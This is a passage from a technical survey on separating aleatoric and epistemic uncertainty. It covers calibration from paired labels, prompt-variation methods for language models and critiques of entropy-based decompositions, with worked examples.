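| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP layers | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

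The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, while its estimated variance stayed the same. Its members had the same difficulty with the scrambled images, so they still agreed. Pair prediction followed the change closely and was about as accurate as the other methods, except the evidential network, whose average predictions were poor to begin with. The comparison somewhat favours pair prediction, because it is the only one trained on the quantity being tested. The other methods received the same two labels as separate examples, which discards the information about which labels belong together.

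The pair predictor was not always calibrated. On this small dataset, it sometimes overfitted and gave negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues reduced with a penalty.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, with later digits appearing less often in training. For the 236th digit, which the model had learned, "That's eight" had a confidence of 1.0. For the 2,506th, which it had not learned, sampled statements that named or spelled one digit had confidences between 0.07 and 0.29. "That is spelled with 5 letters" had 0.28 and "That's an even number" had 0.53. These last two values are close to chance, since three of the ten digits have five-letter names and five are even. But some malformed sentences had confidences in the thousands, although a calibrated model can't exceed 1. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting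 any response whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

In a third test, a model learned routes from experts who knew which part of a frozen lake was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the filter rejected every route across the lake and kept the routes around it. More training would not have helped, because the input did not show where the patch was. The method counts uncertainty from such hidden information as epistemic as long as both labels depend on that information.

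### What more than two labels add

Two labels determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities but not the shape of their distribution, which the entropy decomposition depends on. The following two groups of inputs have the same mean, 0.5, and the same epistemic variance, 0.16:

| True probabilities in the group | Aleatoric entropy (nats) | Epistemic entropy (nats) | Two labels, both positive | Four labels, all positive |
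|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.328 |
| 32% at 0, 36% at 0.5, 32% at 1 | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.410 | 0.343 |

Pairs can't separate these groups. Three labels can't either, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.5, but four can.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* develops the general theory. It uses k-snapshots, which are sets of k independent labels for the same input. The predictor outputs a distribution over lists of class probabilities, and it is higher-order calibrated if that distribution matches the distribution of the true lists over all inputs with the same prediction. If the predictor is calibrated, the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition equals the average true entropy over those inputs, and the epistemic part equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the group mean. This follows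 because equal distributions have equal averages, and it requires no assumption about how the data arise.

With finite k, the predictor only has to match the distribution of snapshots. For yes-or-no outcomes, this gives the first k moments of the true probabilities (the averages of p, p², ..., pᵏ). Two labels are therefore enough for the variance decomposition. Entropy requires more labels, and the number used in the proof grows somewhat faster than one over the permitted error.

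Higher moments also give tighter intervals. If half of a group has a true probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.55, an interval with 95% coverage extends 0.22 on either side of the mean when computed from the second moment and 0.11 when computed from the fourth.

One way to train such a predictor is to treat each possible snapshot as a class. A less demanding way starts from an ordinary classifier trained on single labels. This method groups inputs with similar predictions, collects snapshots for some inputs in each group, and uses the observed label frequencies as the second-order prediction for the whole group. The epistemic part applies to the grouping, which may be coarser than the distinctions the network can make.

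The number of possible snapshots grows quickly with k. With ten classes, ignoring order, there are 55 for two labels and 92,378 for ten. By the theorem, about 8,200 snapshots of two labels, or 12.8 million of ten, are enough to keep the error in a group below 0.1 (on a scale that runs to 2) with 95% confidence. Fewer can be enough in practice. In an experiment on CIFAR-10H that divided 5,000 calibration images into 100 groups, an average of only 50 each, the error in the aleatoric estimate still fell as k increased, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2. Images with a high epistemic share tended to show objects that were closely cropped or at odd angles but that people still recognised easily. Those with a high aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

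### Measuring and correcting the error

Existing methods such as ensembles already output a mean m and a variance σ², so it would be useful to check and repair these numbers without training a new network. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, do this for yes-or-no outcomes. For inputs with the same pair of scores, let η₁ be the rate of positive labels and η₂ the rate at which two labels are both positive. The two-moment calibration error is

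E|η₁ − m| + E|η₂ − (m² + σ²)|

A predictor that outputs m = 0.5 and σ² = 0 for the 0.9 and 0.1 mixture has an error of 0 in the first term and 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 in the second.

Continuous scores rarely repeat, so each value may have only one pair of labels. Ciosek and colleagues show that without further structure, no method can estimate the error reliably for every possible data source, however many pairs it has. One solution is to group similar scores. They instead add a little random noise to m and σ², with a bell-shaped density proportional to 1/cosh(t/h), where t is the size of the change and h sets the width. This makes η₁ and η₂ so smooth that low-degree polynomials approximate them very closely. Regressing the first label and the product of both labels on the noisy scores then gives estimates of η₁ and η₂, respectively.

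The noise smooths the scores for estimation and, unlike dropout masks or random anchors, is not itself meant to measure ignorance. Users choose the largest h that doesn't make predictions noticeably worse, and they have to deploy the noisy predictor because the guarantees apply only to it.

With n pairs, the expected error of the estimate is at most log^{3/2}(n)/√n times a constant that depends on h but not on the data. Ciosek and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on a constant times 1/√n in the worst case, so the rate can improve by at most the logarithmic factor. Because of that factor, going from 10,000 pairs to a million reduces the upper bound only about fivefold, rather than tenfold. A fixed set of groups achieves a rate of 1/√n, but for a different target, the calibration error relative to those groups.

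The same regressions can correct the predictor. Ordinary Platt scaling replaces a score with a probability fitted to held-out labels. Second-order Platt scaling replaces m with η₁ and σ² with η₂ − η₁². Suppose a predictor outputs m = 0.5 and σ² = 0.01 for inputs where half the labels are positive and both labels are positive in 41% of pairs. The corrected values are 0.5 and 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. The corrected predictor is perfectly calibrated when η₁ and η₂ are exact, and its expected error shrinks at the rate above when they are estimated.

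In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on 24 examples. The ensemble's variance had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance, and correction with 20,000 pairs raised this to 0.74. Another simulation shows why the size of the variance estimates matters as well as their ranking. A clinic refers borderline patients to specialists if the expected benefit is large enough. Some patients have one of two hidden subtypes, and the predictor gives them an average variance of 0.06 when the true figure is about 0.145. The raw scores correctly rank these patients above those whose outcomes are only noisy. But the net benefit of a referral calculated from those scores is about 0.06 instead of 0.23, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.1 would refer almost none of these patients.

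The test on real labels is less convincing. It used 300 items from a weather sentiment dataset, with 20 votes each, to find items on which two new workers would disagree. Second-order scaling found 46 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 31 for first-order scaling of the same two scores and 50 for a method that knew the true rates. However, Ciosek and colleagues constructed the two scores themselves instead of taking them from a real predictor. They made neither score informative without the other, and chose the settings on separate data to make second-order scaling's advantage large.

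### Epistemic calibration from single labels

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion that needs only one label per input. A predictor is epistemically calibrated if, among inputs with the same second-order prediction, the share of positive labels equals the mean of that prediction. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a network predicts a mean of 0.5 for every input, but 40% of labels are positive where the spread of its second-order prediction is low and 60% where it is high. If the two groups are equally large, the network is calibrated in the ordinary sense but not epistemically.

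Hoarau derives what the paper calls an impossibility theorem from the definition. If a predictor is epistemically calibrated, its spread adds no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. Hoarau relates this to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, and concludes that such a predictor can't encode bias in its spread. The theorem still allows epistemic uncertainty to be estimated, because the spread can determine how often two labels agree even when it adds no information about a single label.

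The paper also presents the criterion as a test of the variance. Sampled predictions should differ from the observed positive rate r by an average squared distance equal to the reported variance. But that distance is always

(r − m)² + reported variance

so the variance cancels and the only remaining condition is r = m. A predictor that gives every fair coin an even split between 0.9 and 0.1 passes, even though it reports an epistemic variance of 0.16 and the true value is 0. Pairs of labels would expose the mistake, since both would be positive 25% of the time instead of 41%. In Hoarau's experiments on CIFAR-10, random forests had an average error of about 0.04 and deep ensembles about 0.01. These figures compare how well the means are calibrated within groups, not whether the reported variances are the right size.

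### Costs and limits

Most datasets have one label per input, and some can never have more. A hospital, for example, can't observe two independent health outcomes for the same patient. Repeated labels are easier to get when people annotate images or text, or when a small model learns from a large one that it can query many times. In the latter case, the "true" probabilities are the large model's, so the small model learns how well it has matched the large model, including the large model's mistakes. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of labels only for fine-tuning. How to divide a fixed budget between second labels and new inputs is still an open question.

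The method also assumes that annotators are independent draws from the same distribution, which they may not be. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, but the second annotator copies the first on 20% of images. Both labels are then positive with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the estimated epistemic variance is 0.05, even though all the uncertainty is noise. Differences between annotators can instead make the estimate too low. If one annotator says yes to 80% of images at random and another to 20%, both say yes to 16%, and the estimated variance is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. Drawing annotators at random from a large pool for each image avoids the second problem, but annotators can still influence each other.

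Even with ideal labels, the guarantees hold only on average over groups of inputs. Suppose 99% of the inputs in a group have a true probability of 0.5 and 1% have a true probability of 1. A calibrated predictor gives them all a mean of 0.505 and an epistemic variance of 0.0025. For the rare inputs, the squared error of that mean is 0.245, about a hundred times larger than the variance. If those inputs become common after deployment, the predictor will still report 0.0025, because the guarantee holds only for data from the same distribution as the training or calibration pairs. Johnson and colleagues' image tests used data from the same distribution, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* leaves out-of-distribution detection to future work.

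## Splitting the uncertainty of language models by varying the prompt

Predicting pairs of labels takes special training, but most people who use a large language model get it already trained. Often they can only send it text and read the replies. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by changing the prompt and recording how the answers vary.

The standard methods cost too much for most users. A Bayesian network needs a different training procedure, and a deep ensemble needs several trained copies of the model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, consider both generally impractical for language models. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, add that companies selling access to a model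 usually keep its weights private. Sommer and Rügamer did sample a small share of Llama 3's weights, so the obstacles are mainly cost and access.

Hou and colleagues also tried a low-compute approximation of an ensemble. They gave ChatGPT five different sets of example questions and answers, and applied the usual decomposition to its replies. The average aleatoric estimate was 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

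### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy is computed over a list of possible outcomes, which free text does not supply. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France in ten differently worded sentences. If each sentence counts as an outcome, the entropy is log 10 = 2.30 nats, although the model always gives the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers that imply each other and computes the entropy of the group frequencies. Here all ten sentences fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero.

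Grouping must count "very hot" and "fairly hot" as either the same answer or unrelated ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber et al., 2025) uses degrees of similarity instead. The method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes a similarity s for every pair, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that mean the same. It then divides the matrix of similarities by the number of answers and measures uncertainty as the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. For two answers, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the entropy is 0.693 nats when s is 0, 0.325 when s is 0.8, and 0 when s is 1.

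### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues' method, input clarification ensembling, looks for aleatoric uncertainty in the ambiguity of the question:

1. A language model writes several clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", each might name a different country.
2. The model under test answers the question ten times with each clarification attached.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning, which gives a set of answer frequencies for each clarification.
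4. The entropy of the average frequencies is the total uncertainty.
5. The average of the separate entropies is the epistemic part, and the rest is the aleatoric part.

This is the entropy decomposition with clarifications in place of networks and the aleatoric and epistemic labels swapped. The swap makes sense because clarifications differ in what the user might have meant, not in what has been learned, as the members of an ensemble do. A model that knows every country's president will give a single answer for each country, and those answers will differ between countries, so all its uncertainty is aleatoric.

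Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric part could pick out ambiguous inputs. AmbigQA contains real search questions with human annotations of their possible meanings, and AmbigInst contains instructions that are ambiguous by design. The figures are AUROCs for GPT-3.5:

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Aleatoric part, clarifications from a language model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
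| Aleatoric part, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Much of the remaining error therefore comes from the clarifications. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle, and a model that overlooks the second meaning of a question can't write a clarification for it.

Walha and colleagues combine the same procedure with their similarity-based entropy. With Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, this raised the AUROC from 0.635 to 0.692 on AmbigQA and from 0.717 to 0.864 on AmbigInst. With the larger LLaMA 4 Maverick, the result on AmbigQA hardly changed (0.604 against 0.595). The method uses ten answers for each of up to ten clarifications, so one question can require 100 answers. Both papers test the aleatoric part and the total uncertainty, but not the epistemic part alone.

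The epistemic part is the weaker one. Hou and colleagues concede that it departs from the usual definition and requires ambiguity to be the only source of randomness. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can stay above zero even for a model with perfect knowledge. For example, no clarification will settle how a fair coin will land, so the method would assign 0.693 nats of epistemic uncertainty to the toss.

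The aleatoric part can also be too low, because it reflects an ambiguity only if the model's answers change with the meaning. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film may answer Johansson whichever film the clarification names, which gives an aleatoric part of zero.

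Tang and colleagues measure how many valid answers a model can reach. Their method, CircleClar, asks the model for every plausible answer and has it write a clarification that fits each one. It then keeps the answers that the model gives again when it sees only the clarification. This helps a chatbot decide whether it has alternatives to offer, but it gives no warning when the user means something the model has never heard of, such as a 1967 film. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues for measuring the spread of the interpretations directly. The answers add no information about ambiguity if each interpretation has its own answer, and they can hide the ambiguity if some interpretations share one.

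### Rewording the question

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use almost the same procedure with the opposite labels. They reword a question without changing its meaning, so that "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" becomes "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They treat variation in the answers between rewordings as epistemic and variation among repeated answers to one wording as aleatoric. They measure both as variances of embeddings, but entropy can be split the same way.

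Suppose two versions of the *Jungle Book* question give these answer probabilities:

| | Holloway | Johansson | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Version 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The average entropy within a version is 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for the disagreement between versions. Hou and colleagues classify the disagreement as aleatoric and the average entropy as epistemic, while Cox and colleagues do the reverse.

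The table can't show which is right, because the labels depend on whether the two versions have the same correct answer. If version 1 asks about the 1967 film and version 2 about the 2016 film, the correct answer changes, and the disagreement reflects the ambiguity of the original question. If both ask about the 1967 film in different words, the correct answer stays the same, and the disagreement is a fault of the model. So a paraphrasing model that accidentally adds a detail can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other.

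How to classify the variation in answers within one version of the prompt depends on whether a clear question can have several correct answers. Hou and colleagues assume it can't, so they attribute this variation to the model's ignorance. Cox and colleagues call it aleatoric, but they test on trivia questions and search queries that generally have one accepted answer. The correct answer to such a question isn't random, so the variation within versions and the variation between them both come from the model's ignorance. In one of their tests on TriviaQA, the two kinds of variation predicted GPT-3.5's errors about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.870 and 0.869.

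The split also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Halving it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. For one-word answers, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, so the entropy within each version falls from 0.325 to 0.066 and the disagreement rises from 0.368 to 0.627. Hou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, and Cox and colleagues used 1 for GPT-3.5.

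Averages of a few answers also differ by chance. The average of three answers has a third of the variance of a single answer, so about a third of the total would look epistemic even if the wording made no difference. Using four paraphrases and three answers to each, Cox and colleagues measured an epistemic share on TriviaQA of 46% for the chat version of Llama 2 and 44% for the version without chat training, compared with this baseline of 33%. They conclude that chat training makes a model more sensitive to wording.

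Paraphrasing is more clearly useful for estimating the total uncertainty. When GPT-3.5 answered each TriviaQA question 12 times, the total variance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.835 if all the answers were to one wording of the question, and 0.874 if they were spread over four wordings.

### Feeding answers back into the prompt

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024, a method that allows for questions with several correct answers. It adds a candidate answer to the prompt, repeats the question and checks whether the next answer changes. Independent draws from the true distribution of answers would not affect each other, so any dependence between successive answers counts as epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* might answer Elsa two-thirds of the time and Anna one-third. If it has learned both answers, mentioning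 Anna in the prompt should not change those frequencies. But if a model names a certain director for an obscure film 10% of the time, and 60% of the time after the prompt suggests that name, it probably hasn't learned who directed the film.

Johnson and colleagues' pair prediction relies on the same dependence, but iterative prompting uses a model that hasn't been trained on pairs of labels. A model that has learned the correct answers may still defer to the user and repeat a suggested answer, or avoid it because the user seems to want a different one. Either response would look like a lack of knowledge. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) call the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models react when a prompt contradicts what they have learned.

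Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, feed back the model's answers to other questions. In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. If the order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions, a theorem by de Finetti implies that the model behaves as if it had a prior over some hidden parameter of the task. Nobody can sample that parameter directly, so Jayasekera and colleagues bound the two parts of the uncertainty instead:

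1. Choose an extra input and let the model generate an answer to it.
2. Add this imagined example to the prompt and compute the entropy of the prediction for the original input.
3. Average over many imagined answers.
4. Search for the extra inputs that make this average as low as possible.

Imagined examples contain at most as much information as the hidden parameter itself, so the average entropy is an upper bound on the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total therefore gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

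Network B's coin from the first worked example, which lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, shows how tight the bounds are. One imagined toss lowers the average entropy from 0.693 to 0.471 nats, so the epistemic part is at least 0.222, while its true value is 0.368. Two imagined tosses raise the bound to 0.285.

Real language models react to the order of examples in the prompt. Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled prompts and reject extra inputs that shift the average prediction too far, which makes the theory hold only approximately. Their epistemic part covers only what the model could learn from more examples in the prompt, not the gaps left by its original training.

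### Questions with several valid answers

Most tests of these scores use questions with one correct answer, and Tomov and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on this choice. As in DEUP with logarithmic loss, they define the epistemic part as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true answer probabilities and the model's. If only one answer is correct, this divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers then has an epistemic part of at least 1.39 nats, so high entropy does indicate ignorance. If all four answers are correct and equally likely, the same prediction has an epistemic part of zero. Any score computed from the model's answer probabilities alone is the same in both cases.

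Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose each of four models gives probability 1 to a different one of the four answers. The models disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction matches the truth exactly.

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues added answer probabilities to two existing datasets and called the results MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the key words of the question. For a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then computed how often each score ranked two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion weights, except that the ensemble combines three at a time:

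| Score | TriviaQA, one valid answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal features | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The scores did worse as the true probabilities became more evenly spread, and on the most ambiguous questions many ranked the model's errors in reverse order. Iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy, although it was designed for ambiguous questions.

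The results are strong evidence against using these scores without knowing how many answers are valid, but they depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the true answer frequencies. A model that says Elsa 95% of the time and Anna 5% never gives a wrong answer, but it has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.39 nats because it diverges from those frequencies. Tomov and colleagues found that their counts closely matched those from other collections of text, but acknowledged that nobody has shown that models approach such frequencies with unlimited data. They did not test clarification ensembling because they were interested in questions that better phrasing can't resolve.

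*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates two effects that push the scores in opposite directions. Correct responses vary when a question has several valid answers, which makes them look more like errors. If a question is underspecified, however, a model may settle on one meaning and repeat the same answer, so its uncertainty looks low.

### More than two sources

In a conversation, the line between the two kinds of uncertainty can move. A user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not say in which country. For that text alone the uncertainty is irreducible, but the model can remove it by asking. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the two-way split is therefore too limited for interactive systems. They propose three lines of research:

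- Underspecification uncertainty comes from a user leaving out the task or some of the information.
- Interactive learning would let a model choose follow-up questions, taking into account what the user is likely to know and how many questions they will put up with.
- Output uncertainty concerns how the model explains its remaining doubt, for instance by naming the competing answers and what would decide between them.

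Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the old terms useful in training, especially for choosing new data, and they prefer plain numbers when another program reads the output. Their argument about what a chatbot should do is convincing, but they give no formula for the new kinds of uncertainty.

Vashurin and colleagues supply one. They use several models as well as several clarifications, and divide the total into three parts:

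entropy of the average prediction = average entropy after clarification (residual aleatoric) + disagreement between clarifications within each model (specification) + disagreement between models (epistemic)

Each part suggests a different response. If specification uncertainty is high, the system should ask the user for clarification; if epistemic uncertainty is high, the developer should improve the model; and if residual uncertainty is high, the system can avoid the risk only by not answering. On AmbigQA, with a small Gemma model, specification uncertainty detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.501 for the usual aleatoric part computed without clarifications. On conversational questions from which the researchers had removed information, the gain was smaller, from 0.736 to 0.781.

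The price is that the method needs several models again, and that their ignorance can end up in the wrong part. Suppose two models give these probabilities for Holloway:

| | 1967 film | 2016 film | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The total is 0.611 nats, made up of 0.325 residual, 0.184 specification and 0.102 epistemic. If model 2 predicted the answer for the later film as well as model 1 does, the specification part would be 0.368. Model 2's lack of knowledge therefore makes the question look less ambiguous. The residual part also reflects a lack of knowledge, because each film has only one correct answer. That may be why the residual part was the best of the three at detecting wrong answers in Vashurin and colleagues' tests on familiar kinds of input.

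Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide uncertainty by the stage at which it arises. They vary the wording of the prompt, the model and the random sampling of the answer one at a time, and compute a semantic entropy for each. To vary the model, they fine-tune five small sets of added weights with different random seeds. The figures are AUROCs for predicting wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

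| | Wording | Model | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

Disagreement between the fine-tuned models is meant to reveal gaps in their knowledge, but on trivia it predicted errors no better than chance. One likely reason is that all five share the same original weights, and therefore the same gaps. The three scores also overlap and don't add up to a total, so they can't be used to calculate each source's share of the uncertainty.

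Taparia and colleagues call the effect of wording "input ambiguity" and suggest asking the user to clarify when it is high. But their paraphrases, like those of Cox and colleagues, preserve the meaning, so the score measures the model's sensitivity to wording. This sensitivity can be high even when the question is clear, and asking for clarification would then make the user deal with a problem in the model.

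Nan and colleagues sample ten answers, select the questions on which the answers disagree most, and ask a second language model whether the cause is ambiguity, missing knowledge or both, rather than decomposing the uncertainty. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, adding that he served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office that month. These answers show that the model had the relevant facts and that "in 1920" was unclear. Clarifying the questions sharply reduced the uncertainty that the second model had attributed to ambiguity, but had little effect on the uncertainty it had attributed to missing knowledge.

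This diagnosis can also identify the missing fact, which entropy cannot do. However, it doesn't quantify the uncertainty, and it depends on the second model's judgement. It also skips questions to which the first model always gives the same wrong answer.

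## Whether entropy and mutual information measure the right things

Ensembles, evidential heads and reworded prompts produce the second-order distribution Q in different ways, but most methods then apply the same entropy decomposition to it. Even a correct Q would be of little use if the formulas misread it. Wimmer and colleagues argue that they do. They list properties that measures of uncertainty should have, and find that entropy and mutual information lack several of them. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, later checked the same properties for variance. For a yes-or-no outcome the results are:

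| Property | Entropy decomposition | Variance decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| No part is negative | Holds | Holds |
| The epistemic part is zero if Q is a single point | Holds | Holds |
| The epistemic part is highest if Q is uniform | Fails | Fails |
| Spreading Q out around the same mean raises the epistemic part | Holds, despite Wimmer and colleagues' objection | Holds |
| Spreading Q out around the same mean raises the total | Fails, the total stays the same | Fails, the total stays the same |
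| Moving Q towards equal probabilities, with its shape unchanged, raises the aleatoric part | Can fail | Holds |
| Moving Q with its shape unchanged leaves the epistemic part the same | Fails | Holds |

The most discussed failure of mutual information is that it isn't highest when Q is uniform. A uniform Q is a common way to represent complete ignorance, and an evidential head with no evidence outputs it as Beta(1,1), but its mutual information is only 0.193 nats. A Q with half its weight on probability 0 and half on probability 1 has the maximum, 0.693 nats. Yet this second Q represents more knowledge, because it rules out every other probability. Total uncertainty is 0.693 nats in both cases, because it depends only on the mean of Q, which is 0.5 each time.

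Mutual information also changes when the range of Q shifts but its width stays the same. For a uniform Q of width 0.4, it is 0.027 nats between 0.3 and 0.7, 0.030 between 0.45 and 0.85, and 0.047 between 0 and 0.4. Wimmer and colleagues report that shifting Q from the first range to the second doubles mutual information from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, but integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. Their objection is right in principle, but their example greatly overstates the effect.

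The claim that mutual information can fall when Q spreads out is wrong. The example given for it replaces an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This also changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so the example does not isolate the effect of spreading, and mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. Sale and colleagues prove that mutual information always rises when Q spreads out around the same mean, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed mean is convex.

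No measure can have all the properties, because one that rises with spread can't score the uniform distribution highest. If we start with the uniform distribution and replace each probability p by 1 with chance p and by 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same and the spread increases. The result is an even split between a certain yes and a certain no, which the measure must score above the uniform distribution. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement for uniform distributions is controversial, and it seems the better one to give up.

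### The aleatoric part and the sum

Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the aleatoric part is harder to answer. The average entropy depends on the learner's beliefs and may not be close to the real noise, as with evidential heads that have no evidence. For example, the formula gives 0.5 nats both for someone who knows nothing about a coin and for someone who knows it came from a bag in which every bias is equally common, although only the second person has good reason to average over the biases.

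Wimmer and colleagues also question treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the noise.

One experiment used ensembles of ten networks trained on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10. As the training set grew, the average aleatoric estimate fell from 0.71 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the noise in the images had not changed. Such experiments test the networks as well as the formulas, since networks trained on 1% of the data predict poorly. The results also depended on the method. With 1% of the MNIST digits, the epistemic share of total uncertainty was 34% for an ensemble and 99% for a Laplace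 approximation.

### What mutual information does measure

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch defends mutual information as the expected information gain, a standard quantity in active learning and the design of experiments. This defence explains the ranking of the two beliefs above. Under the split belief, learning the true probability reveals the outcome and removes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Under the uniform belief, the true probability might turn out to be 0.5, which would leave the next outcome as uncertain as before. On average, learning it removes only 0.193 nats and leaves 0.5.

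Mutual information therefore measures how much ignorance of the probabilities adds to the uncertainty about one outcome. This differs from how much there is to learn about the probabilities, which becomes clear with several tosses of the same coin:

| Tosses | Mutual information, uniform Q (nats) | Mutual information, split Q (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.693 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.693 |
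| 10 | 0.854 | 0.693 |

Under the split belief, one toss removes all uncertainty, so further tosses add no information. Under the uniform belief, each toss adds a little information, and from seven tosses on, this state of complete ignorance has the higher mutual information. Much of the disagreement thus comes from using a measure designed for one outcome to describe a learner's general state of knowledge. The usual formula is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a single prediction, but mutual information over several outcomes is more appropriate for planning a long series of observations.

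### What a finite number of predictions rules out

Ensembles and sampled perturbations supply only N predictions drawn from Q. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with only N predictions, some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values cannot occur, whatever the networks predict.

Suppose the average probability of a yes is 0.9. With enough predictions, 90% of them could be 1 and the other 10% could be 0, which gives an aleatoric entropy of 0 and an epistemic entropy of 0.325 nats. With only two predictions, the furthest apart they can be is 1.0 and 0.8, which gives an aleatoric entropy of 0.250 nats and an epistemic entropy of 0.075 nats.

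For N = 2 and two classes, the limit always has this form: one prediction is certain, and the other gives some probability s to the opposite class. Writing h(s) for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability s,

aleatoric = h(s) / 2

total = h(s / 2)

and the epistemic part is the difference. Each row below gives the largest epistemic entropy that two predictions can have for that average:

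| s | Average for the favoured class | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.163 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.163 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |

If the networks' average prediction gives one class a probability above two-thirds, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part, however little the networks have learned.

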